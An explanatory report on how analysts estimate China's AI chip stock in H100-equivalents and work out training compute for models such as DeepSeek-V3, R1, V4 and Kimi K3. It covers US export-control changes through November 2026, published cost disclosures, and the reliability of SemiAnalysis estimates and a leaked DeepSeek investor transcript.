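# How outsiders estimate Chinese AI computing power and training runs, and what China can see of American ones

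## What outsiders try to measure, and in what units

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to modern AI. Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, then need more chips to serve the finished models to users. The most powerful of these chips come from American designers, chiefly Nvidia, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. China publishes no audited count of its AI chips, and Chinese developers disclose only part of what they use. Analysts, journalists and governments elsewhere therefore estimate both from technical reports, satellite images, tenders, customs records, court cases and signs of shortage.

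Outsiders need separate estimates for three quantities that public debate often conflates. The compute of a training run is the total arithmetic used to produce one model. The compute stock inside China is the capacity of all AI chips in the country on a given date, regardless of use. The compute available to Chinese firms is also a capacity, but it includes chips abroad that those firms rent remotely.

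Confusing these quantities leads to bad inferences. A company may train a good model on a small part of its chips, so a cheap training run is no evidence that it has few. A map of data centers doesn't show who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which studied a worldwide dataset of large AI clusters, put 15% of their total performance in China and about three-quarters in the United States, with the caveat that customers anywhere can rent many of these machines through cloud services. Estimates of China's total also depend on whether they include rented capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips with rented capacity and about 1.8 million without it.

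American officials and legislators need these numbers to judge export controls. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible figure, nobody can tell how well the controls work or how far ahead the United States is. Forecasters use the numbers because a country's stock of chips, and how fast it grows, limits how much research its developers can do and how large a model they can train and deploy. If governments ever agreed to limit the size of training runs, any government without access to the other side's data centers would have to rely on outside estimates to check compliance. Judging export controls mainly requires figures on chip stocks and rented capacity, while checking a limit on training would require figures on single runs, which are harder to observe from outside.

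### Operations, GPU-hours and utilization

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with decimals. Analysts measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The two units are easy to mix up because they look almost the same.

Developers more often report GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 2,000 chips running for 60 days amount to 2.88 million GPU-hours. Converting that figure into FLOP takes two more facts. One is the chip's peak speed. The other is the model FLOP utilization, or MFU, the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The rest of the time the chips wait for data from memory or from each other, restart after faults, or repeat work. The conversion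 is:

Training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU

Suppose the 2,000 chips in this invented example are H100s, with a peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The run comes to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP at an MFU of 30%, and about 8.2 × 10^24 at 40%. The number format matters more, because peak speed usually halves when the numbers have twice as many bits. If the developer trained in 16-bit format, the same GPU-hours at 30% MFU would yield only about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A report of GPU-hours that omits the chip, the format or the MFU therefore leaves the compute uncertain by a factor of two or more.

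### The H100-equivalent

A stock of chips raises another problem, because the chips differ. China holds several generations of Nvidia hardware alongside processors from Huawei and at least ten smaller domestic designers, and a plain count would treat a weak chip and a strong one alike. Most estimates therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the H100 as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is:

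H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

"Dense" speed is a chip's speed on ordinary work. Nvidia normally advertises the speed "with sparsity", which is twice as high but which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. Epoch AI therefore halves the H100's advertised 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second to get the divisor. Anyone who compares one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed will be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use them.

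The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15 of an H100. US regulators rate chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation uses. The H20's rating is 2,368. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.15 of the H100's 1,979 trillion. The table lists this and other factors, calculated from the unit counts and specifications that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish.

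| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Legal sale in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 0.32 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 1.0 | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | February 2024 to April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | Nvidia | 1.0 | By licence from January 2026 |
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 | Never |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.34 | Domestic chip |
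| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.77 | Domestic chip |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | about 0.26 | Domestic chip |

The Chinese factors are less certain than the American ones. Published specifications for the 910B vary between 280 and 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. No 8-bit figure for the 910C is public, so Epoch AI assumes its 8-bit speed is roughly twice its 16-bit speed. That gives the 910C a factor between 0.76 and 0.81, which is consistent with the roughly threefold gap between the 910C and the B200 that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found separately.

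All of these are theoretical arithmetic speeds, and arithmetic is only part of what a chip does. The H20 is the standard example of how such measures can mislead. When a model answers a user, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights and the stored conversation from memory. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the chip can produce tokens. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H200's but gave it unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, nearly thirteen times the number of H800s they had bought before. Measured in H100e, the H20s total less than twice the H800s, which is a fair comparison for training but greatly understates their capacity for serving users.

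H100e understates the H200, which counts as 1.0, the same as the H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. H100e also leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model. Those links were slower in the A800 and H800 than in the A100 and H100.

Epoch AI has since tried to measure serving separately. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"). The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens of context already stored and about 1,000 new ones per request. On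 that measure one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026 the world's capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. In a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. H100e remains the usual unit for estimates of China's stock, though it suits questions about training better than those about how many users Chinese firms can serve.

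### The four channels

Chips inside China arrive by three routes, and rental abroad adds a fourth source of compute.

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their revenue. Smuggled chips are harder to count, because sellers hide both how the chips leave the legal supply chain outside China and how they reach users inside China. Once installed, a smuggled chip may also deliver less computing power than its specification suggests, since Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips. Domestic chips come mainly from Huawei. Some of its smaller competitors publish sales figures in annual reports or prospectuses, but it is still unclear how well most of these companies' chips perform in practice.

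Rented compute is the hardest to estimate. It includes data centers that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and capacity that they and others rent from cloud companies elsewhere. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China, and none would say. It estimates that rental is the largest of the four channels, but warns that long-distance network delays probably rule out rented compute for large training runs. That warning seems too strong, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside one site, and a developer in Beijing can start and monitor a run in Malaysia without sending much data between the two. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be the more serious obstacle.

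### What Chinese buyers could get, and when

US export controls determine which chips can enter China legally, so every estimate depends on when the rules took effect and when the chips arrived. A large batch of A100s installed in 2021 could have been imported legally, but a batch of B200s would imply smuggling.

- October 2022: The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts chips by their arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, which ends A100 sales. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have nearly the same arithmetic speed and slower links.
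- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits on arithmetic and bars the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20 to fit the new limits and ships it from February 2024.
- April 2025: Washington requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop.
- July 2025: The administration reverses course and says it will approve H20 sales. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from a Washington think tank, later described the approvals as limited. Beijing had objections of its own, and press reports in August described Chinese regulators urging companies to avoid the chip.
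- December 2025: President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: BIS replaces its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers.
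- July 2026: More Chinese buyers hold US licences, but deliveries remain negligible, according to Levi Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.
- August 2026: The first H200s reach ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences. As James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported, each company's US allowance is thought to be up to 100,000 chips, and most of it must stay outside the mainland.
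- 16 November 2026: BIS issues an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers abroad, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia announces that it no longer ships licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the company gave no reason.

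In late November 2026, US rules still allowed licensed sales of the H200 and H20 to China, but Nvidia was not selling any. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. Renting chips abroad, which earlier controls had hardly touched, now faced restrictions.

The H200 episode also shows how hard it is to say when a chip is "in China". Financial Express, citing Reuters, put about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Those 600,000 chips would exceed all of China's earlier legal imports, which ChinaTalk puts at about 460,000 H100e. But the count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. At Epoch AI's estimated 2025 price of $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would buy roughly 80,000 to 110,000 H200s.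 Either Nvidia booked most of the Hong Kong chips in another quarter, or it had not yet booked them, or the count is too high.

### How to read a 90% interval

Careful estimates come with a range, often a 90% interval, which means the estimator is 90% confident that the true value lies inside it. A well-calibrated estimator should therefore still miss about one time in ten. Values near the middle of the range are more likely than values at the ends. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at a median of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Each end differs from the median by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the top much further away in absolute terms. Most estimates in this field have this shape because they multiply uncertain quantities, such as the number of sites and the number of chips per site.

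The interval for the total is usually narrower than the one you get by adding up the low ends and the high ends of the intervals for separate channels. The total is as low as the sum of the low ends only if every channel is at its low end at once, which is unlikely unless the same error affects every estimate.

An interval also depends on the assumptions behind it. ChinaTalk's range for rented compute includes a multiplier for undiscovered capacity, and no data can determine that multiplier. The central figure can be far off even when evidence is plentiful. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure. Epoch AI reports that most of its intervals for chip sales extend by a factor of about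 1.5 in either direction, and an interval that wide would have missed the true figure. Epoch AI has no comparable company disclosure for Huawei's chips and relies on outside analysts' estimates.

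## Calculating a model's training compute from its weights and token count

Only the developer knows how many GPU-hours a training run took, and most developers keep the number to themselves. Outsiders can often work from the finished model instead. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and a model's training compute follows roughly from its size and the amount of text it processed:

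Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical weights that a model learns, and anyone with the released files can count them. The files don't show how many tokens the model processed, so outsiders rely on the developer to report that number.

### Where the six comes from

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight.

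Training adds a backward pass. After each prediction, the training software measures the error and works back through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it. Every layer requires two calculations, each as large as the forward one. The software calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before, and how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes four, and the forward and backward passes together take six. The software adjusts the weights only once per large batch of tokens, which adds almost nothing to the total.

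The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, because the arithmetic it requires depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Epoch AI calculated that attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes about as much arithmetic as the weights do once a text passes 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. Those thresholds apply when the model is answering users. In training, DeepSeek can arrange the same calculation to use less arithmetic, and Epoch AI considers the extra computation minor.

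Most large Chinese models now use a "mixture of experts", in which layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through just a few of them. The skipped experts do no arithmetic for that token in either the forward or the backward pass, so only the active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute 18-fold.

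Epoch AI checked the total against the settings file published with V3's weights. The model has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 selectable experts each, and every expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters, for a total of about 654 billion. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of those parameters. Adding the roughly 17 billion parameters that every token uses gives the 37 billion that DeepSeek states.

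### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, gave unusually full figures for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also disclosed its GPU-hours, which allows a check on the compute estimate. Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from general text, took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. This is 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit format and 17% of its peak in 8-bit format. DeepSeek used a mix of 8-bit and higher-precision formats, so the right peak for comparison lies between the two. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek says it used, the run would have lasted 54 days.

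Epoch AI put the utilization at 23% of 8-bit peak, because it assumed a slower version of the H800 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. It considered even that figure low and attributed it to the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so almost every token had to travel between chips at every layer. Epoch AI calculated that just delivering tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken more than 11 days if all that traffic had gone over the cluster's slower network. The return trips and the backward pass would have made the total several times longer. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by overlapping communication with arithmetic and by keeping traffic on the faster links inside each server.

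For comparison, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that Apertus-70B, a Swiss model that does not use a mixture-of-experts design, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. The same calculation gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, and the H200 has the same peak speed as DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek's figure is somewhat higher, as expected, because its team used 8-bit arithmetic and optimized hard for speed.

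V3's stated parameters, tokens and GPU-hours are therefore consistent with each other. This check would expose a developer who claimed far too few hours for the stated tokens. A quarter of V3's hours would imply that the chips ran at 69% of their 8-bit peak, which is hardly credible for a model of this kind, and a sixth would imply more than 100%. But the check can't detect a developer who understates tokens and hours in proportion. If V3 had really taken 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million hours, double the stated figures, the speed per chip would be the same. The two figures also may not be independent. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2.664 million, the stated total. DeepSeek may therefore have multiplied a measured rate by the token count rather than added up logged hours.

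*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also seems to confirm the figures for V3, but the close match looks like luck. It predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours without relying on DeepSeek's token count. Instead, it applied a rule of thumb that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter to all 671 billion parameters, which gave 13.4 trillion tokens. The same rule would predict under 6 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, but DeepSeek says it trained that model on 32 trillion.

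Analysts disagree about whether to adjust the GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3. ChinaTalk, in an estimate of China's demand for compute, multiplied them by 1.5 because it believes Chinese developers have reasons to understate them. Epoch AI found the figures, if anything, high for a model of this design and saw no evidence of underreporting. Doubters had pointed out that Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and performed worse, but Epoch AI replied that V3 has architectural improvements that Llama 3 lacks. A model's strong performance is therefore not by itself evidence that its developer used much more compute than it reported. The 1.5 multiplier isn't based on a measurement. If the token count is right, it would also imply utilization below 12% of 8-bit peak, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's engineering effort. The unadjusted figure is the better starting point, though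 nobody outside DeepSeek has verified it.

The well-known $5.576 million cost of V3 comes from the same disclosure. DeepSeek added up 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant), then multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The result is a calculated rental price rather than a record of spending, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Much of the public discussion left out that caveat.

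### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. The rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Pro, about three times V3's total. It gives 2.5 × 10^24 for Flash, less than V3, even though Flash processed more than twice as many tokens. DeepSeek put V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of its report and the cost in the introduction, but the V4 report's abstract and introduction give neither figure. Without GPU-hours, V4's token counts can't be tested as V3's was.

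Kimi K3's training compute is harder to calculate because its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, has not disclosed the token count. The company released the weights in July 2026, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Early outside guesses at the active count ranged from 50 to 65 billion, so releasing the weights alone raised some compute estimates by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Moonshot also published a 47-page technical report. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes the report's account of the architecture and reinforcement learning, and research notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, list the training stages in order, but neither gives a token count.

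The best-documented estimate of K3's training compute comes from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), which uses the 35 trillion tokens that the delivery company Meituan reported for its LongCat model. With 104 billion active parameters, the rule gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham reports 2.4 × 10^25 without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the token count. The table shows that uncertainty by applying the token counts that developers disclosed for other models to K3. The figures for Kimi K2, Moonshot's previous generation, come from *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for a model by the Shanghai developer MiniMax come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

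| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | K3's compute with the same tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.8 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
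| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The upper part of that range is more likely. The newer models in the table used about twice as many tokens as the older ones, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot argued that open developers had neglected larger models and more data. Nothing rules out a count of 50 trillion tokens, which would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

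Even the higher figures imply a modest number of chips. At V3's speed per chip, a run of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 12,000 H800s for 60 days. That is less than 1% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China has, excluding rented capacity.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of DeepSeek-R1

The formula covers only pre-training. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The compute for this stage depends on how many answers the model generates and how long they are, neither of which can be determined from the weights.

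DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, started from V3. DeepSeek disclosed no cost for the extra training at the time, so Epoch AI estimated it. From charts in the R1 paper, Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. It took 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, which gave a total of about 2 trillion generated tokens. For each token, it counted eight operations per active parameter: four to generate the token (twice the usual number, because V3's attention requires more computation) and four for the backward pass. The total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million if the training ran as efficiently as V3's.

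Epoch AI gave no range for this estimate. It said the number of questions per step was the biggest uncertainty and could quite plausibly be half what it assumed. It also allowed for a second round of reinforcement learning that might have cost as much as the first. It still put the total cost of everything between V3 and R1 at about $1 million, which it thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

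DeepSeek published its own figure of $294,000, using 512 H800s, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The paper's supplementary cost table splits the sum into three stages: training R1-Zero, an experimental version that used only reinforcement learning; creating examples for fine-tuning; and training R1 itself. The table below lists those stages after V3's, all priced at $2 per GPU-hour.

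| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Headlines that R1 cost $294,000 to train left out the base model it was built on, which accounts for 95% of the total. If DeepSeek's numbers are right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high for all of R1's extra training and about five times too high for R1-Zero. Epoch AI got the duration about right, calculating that generating the answers would take seven to eight days. DeepSeek's figures of 101,000 GPU-hours and 512 chips work out to just over eight days. But Epoch AI had assumed the work would run on V3's cluster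 of 2,048 chips, four times as many as DeepSeek reports.

A similar disclosure from MiniMax makes the scale believable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 at about 258,000 GPU-hours and $530,000, also on 512 H800s. Running 512 chips for three weeks gives the same number of hours, so this figure too appears to have been calculated from the chip count and duration rather than measured.

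Converting such hours into FLOP is harder than for pre-training, because chips spend much of reinforcement learning generating text, at low utilization. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 1% to 20% utilization, R1's 147,000 GPU-hours could represent 5 × 10^21 to 1 × 10^23 FLOP. The top of that range is about 3% of V3's pre-training compute.

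That share has probably grown since. For K3, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine separate "teacher" models, then trained a single model to imitate them. The model practised and took tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts their number at 51.2 million. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4 and merged them. The formula gives the same compute for the April preview of V4-Flash and the improved version DeepSeek released at the end of July 2026. Cunningham notes that the two have the same architecture and size, and that the gains came from further post-training.

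### Synthetic data, experiments and failed runs

Developers increasingly train on text generated by other models. The formula counts the compute used to train on those tokens but not the compute used to generate them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the generating model, not counting attention. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of V3's size would therefore take at least 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of V3's own training compute. This figure rises quickly if the developer uses a larger model or discards most of the output. Moonshot built a large system to generate practice tasks for Kimi K2, and DeepSeek used an R1-series model to train V3 to reason.

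Sometimes computation that contributes to a model runs on another company's chips. Denain and Wu cite a claim by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. The compute used to generate those answers doesn't belong in a count of Chinese hardware, though MiniMax's models may have benefited from it.

Experiments and failed runs take far more compute. Before a final run, developers test designs on smaller models, compare datasets and abandon failed attempts. Denain and Wu had a rare chance to measure this when MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research and development compute. MiniMax had spent $141 million over four quarters and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs for each company's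 released models, then calculated what share of this spending those runs made up.

Final runs came to 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Nobody outside the company knows what it cost to train, and Denain and Wu gave a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because they could not remove video research from the total spending.

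These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher. Cunningham's rule of thumb, that a final run may be one-fifth or less of a program's compute, gives a similar share. If V3's final run had the same share of DeepSeek's spending as final runs had at these three companies, the whole program would have used between $25 million and $58 million of compute at rental prices, compared with $5.6 million for the final run alone.

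## What developers say about their hardware, and how far it can be checked

A disclosed training run shows only the minimum number of chips a developer must have. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s while using twenty times as many chips for other work.

### SemiAnalysis on DeepSeek's chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (January 2025) that they believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. *DeepSeek*, an article about the analysis on the German technology site heise, lists the other 30,000 as H20s and adds 10,000 older A100s.

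SemiAnalysis' estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips is easy to confuse with a larger one from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, who told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. According to heise, he may have mixed up the H100 with the Hopper generation as a whole. If each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, SemiAnalysis' estimate comes to about 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's figure.

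The 2.79 million GPU-hours for V3's final run would take about 56 hours on 50,000 chips if an H20 were equal to an H800. Allowing for the H20's slower arithmetic raises that to nearly five days. DeepSeek couldn't have used all the chips this way, because they were spread over several sites and shared with High-Flyer's trading, but together they could have done the arithmetic for the run more than once a week.

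SemiAnalysis published little evidence for the count. The free part of the article presents it as a belief, without purchase records or named suppliers, and refers readers to the firm's Accelerator Model for details. The article also puts DeepSeek's server spending at $1.6 billion, but the analysts calculated this from the number of chips, at an average of about $27,000 each, so it isn't separate evidence. Patel and colleagues wrote that they were "confident" DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

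Their suggestion that DeepSeek left compute out of its R1 paper to avoid revealing a larger stock also looks weak now, because the 512 H800s that DeepSeek later reported were only a quarter of what V3 used. Most of the estimate is still plausible. High-Flyer bought its A100s in 2021, before the export controls, Nvidia sold H800s and H20s to China legally, and DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. The 10,000 H100s are the weakest part, since no legal sale could explain them.

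### The leaked transcript

Figures attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a meeting with investors spread online. 姚 (2026) looked into the transcript's origin in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"). According to the PDF, the recording dates from 20 May and the transcript from 16 July. Speech-recognition software transcribed 3 hours and 44 minutes of audio, and an AI system tidied the text without separating the speakers. Some names and numbers may be wrong, according to a note in the file. 姚 found neither the audio nor any public confirmation from DeepSeek.

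The meeting almost certainly took place. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reported that the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily had obtained a record of it, which an institution involved in the investment verified. Bloomberg had described similar remarks by Liang in May, two months before the leak. On 25 July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated at the publicity. Both reactions would be unlikely if the record were forged. But none of this confirms the individual numbers in a machine transcript.

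One of those numbers allows a rough check on SemiAnalysis's estimate. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese digest of the transcript, Liang put DeepSeek's compute at 20,000 "H-equivalent" cards. If he meant H100s, that is less than the 24,500 H100e SemiAnalysis had estimated sixteen months earlier, even though Liang also said DeepSeek bought every chip it could find at a reasonable price. SemiAnalysis may have counted too many, or Liang may have left out chips that belong to High-Flyer. It is also unclear whether his 20,000 includes any Huawei hardware.

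Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, which he equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. 張's *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解* ("DeepSeek investor meeting exposed: Liang Wenfeng says Nvidia's moat is crumbling fast") identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s and says DeepSeek obtained them to get Huawei's software ecosystem working. Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio by comparing Nvidia's GB300 with the Ascend 950DT. The last column of the table applies each result to DeepSeek's 16,000 chips.

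| Basis of comparison | Ascend chips per Nvidia chip | Nvidia equivalent of 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Liang's reported ratio | 4 | 4,000 |
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 | 8,000 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 | 3,200 |
| Serving users | 2.9 to 3.3 | 4,800 to 5,500 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

Huawei's chips do better at serving models than at training them because serving depends heavily on memory, where the 950DT comes closest to the GB300. Training depends more on arithmetic and requires the whole cluster to exchange updates constantly, so slow links and failed chips delay it more.

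The serving and training figures come from Cunningham's model of the hardware, not from a side-by-side test. DeepSeek probably didn't have the 950DT in May. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that Huawei's roadmap scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2026. The version due in the first quarter was the 950PR, which Huawei designed for certain stages of answering users. Four Ascend 950s to one GB300 is a fair rule of thumb for serving, but Liang seems to have applied it to training as well. OKDIARIO reports him saying that training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. At Cunningham's training ratio, it would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s.

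### What "trained on Huawei chips" means for V4

When DeepSeek released its V4 preview on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had also used Ascends for some of the training. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes V4 as "tuned to run" on the Ascend 950, which refers to running the finished model rather than training it.

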